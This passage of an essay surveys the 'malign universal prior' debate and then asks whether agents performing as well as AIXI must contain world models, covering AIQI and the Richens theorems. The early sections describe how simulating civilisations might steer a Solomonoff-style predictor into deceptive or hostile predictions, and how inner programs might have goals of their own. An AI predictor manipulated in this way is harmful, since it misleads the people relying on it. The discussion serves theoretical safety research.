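Cohen argues against premise 4 in his *Response to “What does the universal prior actually look like?”* (2021). He considers a Turing machine that simulates a universe on its work tapes and writes to a separate output tape, which it never reads. Nothing that happens in the simulated universe can then be evidence about what the machine writes. For every machine that writes a 1 in a given situation, there is an equally simple one that writes a 0.

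Suppose the inhabitants know everything about the machine except 80 output instructions, each of which could write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. There are $3^{80}$ possibilities, or about $10^{38}$, and the inhabitants can't work out which one is correct, however intelligent they are. Cohen also thinks that if inhabitants believed they existed only because their world was predicting something correctly, they would have little reason to spoil the prediction, and most would prefer to carry on as usual.

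Christiano replied that an honest program has the same difficulty. A rule that reads the data from one particular camera on Earth is also a tiny fraction of all possible output rules, and nobody built the camera to be easy for a Turing machine to find. The inhabitants can ignore the rules they have no hope of controlling and aim at many of the others at once. They could arrange matter in clumps the size of stars, produce particle collisions with unprecedented energies, or build a quadrillion cameras, though they would never learn whether this worked. Randomising would also greatly reduce the expected resources needed, since a civilisation that tried this with a probability of 1 per cent would lose only about 7 bits.

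Cohen's point about ignorance is correct, but it doesn't settle the matter, because Christiano's argument compares two unlikely output rules. Christiano thinks the comparison favours the inhabitants by a huge margin, but he calls this conclusion tentative and says new considerations could overturn it. Neither he nor Cohen counts the relevant programs.

Cohen's other objection seems harder to answer. If concentrating on important decisions improves predictions so much, a program could do this directly, without simulating any agents, and it would never turn hostile. Christiano thinks describing the universal prior inside itself would usually take more bits than describing a simple universe with life. Cohen replies that the inhabitants of that universe have to do the same calculation, so their program doesn't avoid the overhead. Who is right again depends on program lengths that nobody has worked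 out.

### Cost, conflict and simulated cameras

The inhabitants would need to understand how people in another universe use the prior. In *Am I confused about the “malign universal prior” argument?* (2024), nostalgebraist objects that this requires a gap between the computing power needed to use the prior and that needed to understand it well enough to control it. A commenter replied that such gaps are common, because different algorithms for the same problem can differ greatly in efficiency. This is true of many problems, but it doesn't show that there is such a gap here. Xu adds that the inhabitants might do the calculation once and gain influence over many universes.

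Xu thinks the influence of agents in different universes need not cancel out, even if they want different things, because the weights fall so steeply with program length that a single simple universe could dominate any particular decision. Even a hundred equally influential civilisations could each act with a probability of 1 per cent, or agree on a compromise.

David Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks the Solomonoff prior isn't essential to the problem. He imagines asking a superintelligent predictor whether to fight some aliens or accept their territorial demands. The predictor concludes that it is probably in a simulation, because civilisations could easily simulate many predictors facing this choice. It predicts whatever the simulators would be most likely to show it, so if they favour the aliens, it will advise accepting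 the demands.

Matolcsi thinks the main mistake was to ask for probabilities and ignore the stakes. The decision matters far more in an unsimulated universe, where large regions of space depend on it, so we should give that case more weight even if it is less probable. AIXI can't use this remedy because its rewards are part of its inputs, so a reward of 1 from a simulator counts the same as a reward of 1 from anywhere else.

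The danger also depends on which sources of data the predictor's hypotheses cover. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that a model that is very uncertain about how its cameras work might give some probability to their being simulated. A predictor whose hypotheses all concerned one particular physical camera wouldn't have this problem. AIXI's hypotheses include every computable way of producing its inputs, so it can't exclude simulated cameras in advance.

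### A predictor that doesn't expect to be in a computer

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), by Cole Wyeth, is the most recent detailed discussion of the argument. Wyeth had thought that the argument failed because, if a good method of induction implies that we may be in a simulation, we should believe that we may be, so the simulators aren't exploiting an error. He explains why he no longer finds this objection sufficient.

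Wyeth calls the universe with the predictor Predictoria and the one with the hostile agents Adversaria. He points out that the universal mixture doesn't assume it is running on a computer. Under the mixture, its inputs could just as well come from a random cloud of dust, so it needs extra bits to explain why they come from a robot on an inhabited planet. The Adversaria hypothesis explains this with fewer bits, because the agents in Adversaria only care about decision-makers. But we already know that anything that makes inferences about our universe is part of it, so the mixture is giving Adversaria extra weight for explaining something that shouldn't be surprising.

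Wyeth compares this to an argument for God. A person who finds it surprising to be a thinking being rather than a rock might conclude that another thinking being must have arranged it. He had expected Solomonoff induction to rule out such reasoning, but now believes the method gives it more weight than we might.

He still doubts that the prior is malign in practice. He isn't sure whether Adversaria's laws take fewer bits than its shorter pointer saves. Adversaria should also lose weight over time, because important moments will pass in Predictoria without any intervention. If the hypothesis assigned a one-half chance of intervention to each such moment, ten uneventful ones would reduce its weight by a factor of 1,024. Wyeth expects the real decline to be slow, so the fear of Adversaria could influence decisions for many years.

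The argument also changes for an agent that somebody could build. One commenter on Wyeth's post suggested limiting the length and running time of programs, which preserves an error bound relative to efficient predictors. Another replied that such limits would usually exclude our universe from the hypotheses, because simulating it takes too much computation. They would presumably exclude Adversaria for the same reason. The surviving programs would have to be faster methods of prediction, and the second commenter worried that some might have goals of their own. Xu mentions two other possible remedies, penalising slow programs and choosing the reference machine in a way that outsiders can't easily predict, but thinks either could fail.

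The argument requires some short programs whose outputs depend on the choices of goal-directed agents, and these programs must have enough combined weight to change the predictions. The agents don't have to be conscious, and nothing has to simulate them. This is easiest to state on the program reading. On the distribution reading, one component can be a universe that involves chance, and this component gives high probability to accurate data followed by a deception. On the function reading, a malign prior is one that makes certain bad predictions after certain histories. The agents then explain why someone should expect those predictions, but they are not parts of the predictor.

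### Is a mixture of minds a mind?

Even if some of AIXI's programs contain minds, their weighted sum need not be a mind. Whether a whole is a mind seems to depend on how its parts work together. A city contains minds without being one, and a brain can have a mind although none of its neurons does.

On the program reading, the programs in the mixture hardly interact. Suppose two programs have equal weight, and one simulates Ann, who answers "yes" to every question, while the other simulates Bob, who always answers "no". The mixture gives "yes" a probability of 1/2, but this doesn't describe an undecided person, because Ann and Bob are both certain of their answers. Neither program can read the other, and the sum uses only their weights and printed answers. A device that ran both would therefore contain two simulated people and some arithmetic. Lowering the weight of Ann's program to 1/1,000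 would reduce its effect on the prediction without making the simulated Ann any less of a person.

A brain also combines the results of partly separate processes, but those processes exchange signals and change each other's activity. In the mixture, one program's success affects another program only by changing the other's share of the total weight.

The inference has a different problem if the hypotheses are read as distributions. A program that simulates Ann and a program that always prints "yes" assign the same probabilities to the possible answers, so they correspond to the same distribution. That distribution describes Ann's answers but not how she arrives at them. It therefore doesn't contain Ann, and the argument from parts to whole lacks the part it needs. A less predictable person would have a more complicated distribution, but it would still consist only of probabilities of possible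 answers.

On the function reading, the argument also fails at its first step, because the function has no particular list of parts. We can produce the predictions of the Ann-and-Bob mixture by tossing a hidden coin once and then always giving the same answer, with no people involved. This doesn't rule out a predictor being a mind. Someone who believes that the right behaviour is enough for a mind could still count a sufficiently capable predictor as one. But the reason would be what the predictor does, and it would apply equally if none of the hypotheses described a person.

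## Does behaving as well as AIXI require a model?

Two lines of work seem to reach opposite conclusions about whether any agent that acts as well as AIXI must have a model of its environment. Kim and Lee (2026) describe an agent that eventually does about as well as AIXI without predicting its environment. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that can achieve enough different goals has a world model, however its designers built it.

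### From agent-like behaviour to agent-like structure

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, by which he meant something like a world model, a goal, and a search for outputs that would lead to the goal according to the model. He didn't think the question was well specified, and he doubted that anyone could define its terms so that the answer would be both true and useful, but he thought that trying might show what the terms should mean.

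A lookup table is the obvious counterexample. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of up to an hour. It answers each remark by finding a stored conversation whose opening matches the exchange so far and printing the next line. The machine would talk as well as a person, but Block argued that the only intelligence involved was that of its programmers. He thought that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it.

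Garrabrant's answer to lookup tables was that finding the right entries may require an agent-like process. Whoever wrote the card with the two-button policy, for example, first had to compare the expected rewards in environments A, B and C. A program that prints every possible table doesn't avoid this work, because somebody still has to pick out the good table. Garrabrant therefore allowed the agent-like architecture to be in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought the program to our attention. This makes his conjecture more plausible but less relevant to AIXI's contents, because somebody can use a model to write the card without putting the model in it.

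We can sometimes tell from a program's size that it isn't a lookup table. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (Harwood, 2025) calculates the minimum size of a program that stores a given set of inputs and outputs as a table. A shorter program that gives all the right outputs can't be a pure table. If the table has T entries in total, counting inputs and outputs separately, an entry that occurs f times needs at least $\log_2(T/f)$ bits on average. A thousand different inputs with a thousand different outputs make 2,000 entries of about 11 bits each, or about 21,900 bits. If the outputs are only Left and Right, equally often, each output needs two bits, and the minimum falls to about 13,000 bits.

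For an agent with two buttons and rewards of 0 or 1, a table for 100 presses would need about $10^{30}$ entries, so no practical device could play well on every series of rewards by looking up its moves. However, Harwood's argument requires us to know the program's length, and it excludes only pure tables. Readers pointed out that a program can calculate something simple first and then look up the rest. Harwood replied that such a program still does part of the calculation. Ruling out a table also doesn't establish that there is a model, since the device that follows Laplace's rule with two counters is neither a table nor a collection of biased coins.

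In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, John Wentworth (2022) asks for a theorem showing that if a system robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small share of their possible states, it very probably contains a world model and a search process. Each must be a separate part that exchanges only certain kinds of information with the rest of the system. The search process, for example, receives a goal and returns a plan. Wentworth would not accept a proof that the system only behaves as if it had these parts.

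A commenter on Wentworth's post sketched a planner that might never store a model representing its overall beliefs. It draws a few candidate models at random and scores each by how well it fits the data. It then adjusts its plan slightly to do better under each model, in proportion to the scores, and repeats the process with new candidates. The commenter argued that it would eventually reach the same plan as an agent that worked out its beliefs before planning, though generally with more computation. Another reader correctly objected that the planner still has to produce candidate models, though it doesn't keep any of them. The commenter thought it would be more interesting to prove that the most efficient agents separate modelling from planning.

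Alex Altair published another version of the problem in 2024. Dovetail, a research group that works on the problem, conjectures on its page *Agent structure problem* that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure. If this is false, some systems could perform well across a wide range of environments without agent-like structure, and Dovetail expects such systems to be less dangerous. All of these versions are still conjectures.

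### An agent that predicts its own returns

Kim and Lee's agent is called AIQI, for Universal AI with Q-Induction, where Q is the usual symbol for the value of an action. AIQI's hypotheses are about its future reward, and none of them has to predict the next observation.

The agent's return at step t is the discounted average of its rewards from then on. AIQI predicts a simplified return that covers only the next H rewards and is rounded down to a multiple of 1/M:

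$$z_t=\frac1M\Big\lfloor M(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}\Big\rfloor$$

Here γ is the discount factor, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. For example, if γ is 1/2, H is 2 and M is 4, a reward of 1 followed by 0 gives a return of 1/2, and a reward of 0 followed by 1 gives 1/4.

A return-predictor is a rule that gives the probability of each possible return, given the history and the agent's next action. AIQI has a mixture of return-predictors with positive weights and updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

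Returns arrive late. With H = 2, the return for step 4 depends on the reward at step 5, so the agent doesn't yet know that return when it chooses its action at step 5. AIQI therefore cycles through N mixtures, where N is at least H. If N is 2, one mixture handles the odd steps and the other the even steps. At step 5, the odd mixture can learn from the returns for steps 1 and 3, which the agent knows by then.

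To choose an action, AIQI uses the current mixture to calculate the expected return of each possible action. It takes the best one with probability 1 − τ, where τ is small, and otherwise picks an action at random. It doesn't simulate the environment or plan later actions.

AIQI predicts its returns instead of its environment, but the theorems about it require a grain of truth, meaning that each mixture must include the true distribution of those returns. That distribution depends on both the environment and AIQI's own later actions. Those actions depend in turn on the mixtures, so the hypotheses must include one that correctly predicts the returns of the agent using them. AIXI doesn't need such a hypothesis when it is alone in a computable environment, because its hypotheses don't predict its actions. Kim and Lee satisfy the condition for AIQI with reflective oracles.

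### How well AIQI does

Kim and Lee show how to set AIQI's parameters so that, with probability 1, its expected return eventually stays within any chosen tolerance ε > 0 of the best possible from its current position. This holds in every environment for which AIQI has a grain of truth. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, it is enough for AIQI to explore with probability 0.001, round returns to thousandths, look 66 rewards ahead and use 104 mixtures.

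A small game shows how AIQI can do this without planning. Suppose presses come in pairs, with a reward after each pair. Left followed by Left gives 1, Left followed by Right gives 0, and any pair that starts with Right gives 0.2. At first, AIQI might choose its second press carelessly, so that starting with Left looks worse than starting with Right. But after a Left, it has to predict only the next reward, and it soon learns to press Left again. Whenever it then starts with Left by chance, it receives 1 almost every time. Its forecast for starting with Left rises above 0.2, and it begins to start with Left on purpose, without ever working out that one press would lead to the other.

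The proof depends on the random actions because they keep testing the forecasts for actions that AIQI would otherwise avoid. Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that a deterministic policy such as AIXI's can't have this kind of guarantee for tolerances below 1/4. We saw the reason in the dogmatic agent that never tried Left.

A further theorem compares AIQI with AIXI directly. For any mixture ξ of the environments that the guarantee covers, AIQI's expected return under ξ eventually comes within ε of the maximum, which AIXI attains by definition. AIQI doesn't use ξ, which appears in the theorem only as a standard of comparison. Kim and Lee also apply their method to Self-AIXI and show that adding random exploration removes the need for the doubtful assumption in the original proof.

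Kim and Lee's theorems show only that AIQI eventually gets close to the best return still possible from wherever it has ended up, and they give no bound on how long this takes. Suppose one of two buttons destroys all future reward. With τ = 0.001, AIQI presses that button at random once in 2,000 steps on average, even after learning to avoid it. The best possible return is then zero, and AIQI attains it. AIXI maximises its expected reward from the first cycle, so it would avoid the button if it believed that pressing it would destroy all future reward. An agent can therefore do as well as AIXI in Kim and Lee's sense while collecting much less reward in total.

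AIQI can also fail, however long it learns, if it has to learn from the record of another agent's actions. In the game with pairs, suppose the other agent starts with either button equally often, but follows a Left with another Left only one time in ten. It then earns 0.1 on average when it starts with Left and 0.2 when it starts with Right. AIQI learns these averages correctly and prefers Right. An agent that learned the rules of the game from the same record would press Left twice and receive 1.

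Kim and Lee prove that examples of this kind exist for every horizon of at least two steps. They call an agent self-optimising if it learns to act optimally from the history that some other policy produces. Hutter showed in 2002 that AIXI learns to do this whenever any policy can. The difference comes from what each agent predicts, since the rules of the game stay the same whoever is playing, but returns depend on how the player continues to play.

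The record does include what happens after each second press. If AIQI reached that point, its mixture would predict 1 after Left and 0 after Right (before discounting). Its forecasts therefore contain the information it needs to find the best pair of presses, but its decision rule doesn't combine the forecasts for the two presses.

Kim and Lee also built a computable version of AIQI with context tree weighting and compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW, the agent of Veness and colleagues, on a rock-paper-scissors game against an opponent with a predictable habit, three-card poker, and a grid of 16 squares. In eight runs of each, the AIQI version did better given the same computing time. It needed much less time per move because it didn't have to sample possible futures. However, Kim and Lee ran it for 100,000 moves and the older agent for 10,000, and in the grid they also reduced the number of futures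 the older agent could sample. They note that the older agent can reach optimal play with far more computation. The experiments therefore show that an agent can use less computation by not planning with a model, but they don't show that AIQI learns more from each move.

### Deriving a model from competence

The oldest theorem of this kind is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970 as "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point out that it proves much less than its title suggests. It shows that at least one of the best regulators responds as a deterministic function of the system's state, and that function may be constant. If shutting a valve keeps a tank's water level steady in any weather, "keep the valve shut" is a perfect regulator, but it would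 be strange to call that rule a model of the weather.

Richens and Everitt prove a more informative result about agents that can adapt. Their agent makes one decision with a known utility, in a world of variables that influence one another. The theorem has three main premises:

- The decision affects the utility directly, but not by changing any of the variables that the utility depends on.
- The best decision isn't the same for all probabilities that the variables might have.
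- The agent decides optimally after every local intervention, which changes one variable without regard to the others, and after every random mixture of such interventions. It knows which intervention has taken place.

For almost all such problems, the agent's decisions then determine the causal relations and probabilities of all the variables that influence the utility. If the decisions are only nearly optimal, they determine an approximate causal model whose errors grow in proportion to the agent's losses when those losses are small.

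To extract the model, we gradually change the mixture of interventions and note when the agent changes its decision. Suppose it bets on rain or no rain and wins 1 if it is right. We tell it that someone will make it rain with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. If the agent switches its bet to rain at q = 0.375, the total probability of rain at that point must be 1/2, so the natural probability p satisfies 0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5, which gives p = 0.2. We can find causal relations in a similar way. If the agent bets on rain when a barometer falls, but ignores the barometer when someone has pushed the needle down, we can infer from its bets that the needle doesn't cause rain.

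As it stands, this theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, because AIXI's actions change the world that later rewards depend on. Richens and Everitt expect that one could extend it to such cases. The theorem also requires the agent to do well immediately after each change, whereas the guarantees for AIQI allow it any amount of time to learn about a new environment.

The 2025 theorem does cover agents that act repeatedly. It applies to environments with finitely many states, where the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent can observe every state and can reach it from any other. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an approximation of these probabilities for every state and action. The agent is a policy that receives a goal along with the history. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such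 sequences. For every such goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible.

We can then infer from the agent's choices how likely an action is to have a certain effect. Suppose we want to know how often a sticky door opens when pushed. We give the agent the goal of either pressing Left and then having the door open at most r times in ten pushes, or pressing Right and then having it open more than r times in ten pushes. The agent can't change how often the door opens, so it should press the button that goes with the more probable outcome. If the door opens with probability 0.3, the chance of at most two openings is 0.38, and the chance of at most three is 0.65. An optimal agent therefore presses Right for r = 2 and Left for r = 3. From this switch alone, we can infer that the probability is between about 0.26 and 0.36. More pushes would narrow the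 range.

For an agent that is less than optimal, Richens and colleagues prove that an estimate $\hat P$ obtained in this way differs from the true probability P by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For example, if P is 1/2, δ is 0.1 and n is 201, the error is at most about 0.05. For any δ below 1, we can make the error as small as we like by using long enough goals. The theorem doesn't require the agent to know much about rare events, because an error of 0.05 is 50 times as large as a probability of 0.001.

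Richens and colleagues also show that short-sighted agents don't need a world model. If all of an agent's goals concern the state immediately after its first action, even perfect performance places no limits on what the probabilities might be. The agent only needs to know which action is best for each goal, not how likely any action is to succeed.

They tested a simplified version of the method on agents trained in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

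*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the premises by allowing agents that randomise and environments that the agent can't fully observe. It also weakens the requirement on goals, which need to combine only two sequences, whereas the goal with ten pushes combines all 1,024 possible sequences of openings. Acting at random some of the time, as AIQI does, therefore isn't enough for an agent to avoid encoding its environment.

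These theorems show that the policy determines a world model. Richens and colleagues say that they don't show whether the agent uses the model to plan. The result would also hold for a giant table that listed the right action for every goal and history, since we could query the table with the same questions about the door. The agent "contains" a model in the sense that an observer could work one out from its behaviour, but not necessarily in the sense that the model is a separate part of the procedure that produces the behaviour. This is why the theorems don't solve Wentworth's problem.

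### Do the two lines of work conflict?

The apparent conflict is partly about words. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that "world model" is still ambiguous and that people use it for anything from learned simulators to models that generate video. Kim and Lee conclude that an agent can be asymptotically optimal without an *explicit* world model, while Richens and colleagues prove that general agents have at least an implicit one, so both claims could be true of the same agent.

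The theorems also have different premises. AIQI tries to maximise a single reward, which is part of its input, and it takes no separate goal as input. Doing well by one standard may require little knowledge. If pressing Left always gives a reward of 1 and pressing Right gives less, the best policy is to press Left, whether Right would give 0.9 or nothing. An agent that could also pursue the goal of receiving exactly 0.9 would need to know what Right gives. AIQI's optimality for its own reward therefore doesn't satisfy the premise of the 2025 theorem.

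Neither does AIXI's, for the same reason. Richens and colleagues describe another version of their theorem that seems closer to AIXI, in which the agent only has to do well by its own beliefs. The same questions then reveal the agent's beliefs, even false ones. But we would still have to give the agent many goals, and AIXI's formula allows only one.

We could get around this by putting the goals in the environment. For example, a screen could show AIQI a new random goal every so often, and AIQI could receive a reward of 1 if it achieves that goal. The goal would then be part of the history, so a single policy could respond to many goals. If AIQI became good at all of them, and the environment behind the screen met the other conditions, we could extract a model of that environment from how AIQI's policy responds to goals such as the one about the door, even though nobody had put a world model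 into AIQI.

AIQI's guarantee covers only some of these goals, because AIQI discounts later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps adds about 0.0037 to the return. If AIQI is within 0.001 of the best return, its probability of achieving a goal that takes this long can fall short of the best possible by at most about 0.27. A reward that arrives after 1,000 steps adds less than a millionth, so AIQI could fail at every such goal and still meet the guarantee. But the 2025 theorem yields an accurate model only when the goals are long. An agent with a fixed discount factor may therefore have to encode only a rough model of its environment, even in a world designed to test it.

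We can also look for a model in the return-predictors themselves, without using AIQI's choices. Returns at successive steps are related, because today's expected return consists of the next reward and the return expected after it. Suppose γ is 1/2 and the only possible inputs are rewards of 1 and 0. AIQI forecasts a return of 0.5 if it presses Left. It would forecast 0.6 for the following step if it received a 1, and 0.4 if it received a 0. If p is the probability of a 1, and we ignore the cutoff at H rewards, consistency requires

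$$0.5 = p\,(0.5 + 0.5\times 0.6) + (1-p)\,(0.5\times 0.4)$$

so p is 1/2. We have derived a probability that belongs to the environment from forecasts that mention only returns. In this sense, the return-predictors do hide an environment model.

The hidden model has gaps, however. With three or more possible inputs, this one equation no longer determines their probabilities. AIQI predicts a whole distribution of returns, which gives more equations, but not always enough. If a lamp turns red or blue after each press and its colour has no connection with any reward, no forecast of returns will reveal how often it turns red. AIXI's mixture predicts the colour as well as the rewards. The calculation also assumes that the forecasts agree with one another. AIQI uses separate mixtures to forecast returns at successive steps, and nothing in its design forces these forecasts to agree before they have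 converged on the truth. Until then, the equation might give a probability above 1.

Some of the return-predictors in AIQI's mixture could be programs that simulate an environment and the agent's later actions, then add up the rewards. The grain-of-truth condition requires only a hypothesis that gives the right probabilities, whether or not it simulates anything. In Kim and Lee's experiments, context trees compute the forecasts from stored counts of past returns. A more powerful version might predict returns best by simulating the environment. It would then contain an explicit world model, even though Kim and Lee class the agent as model-free.
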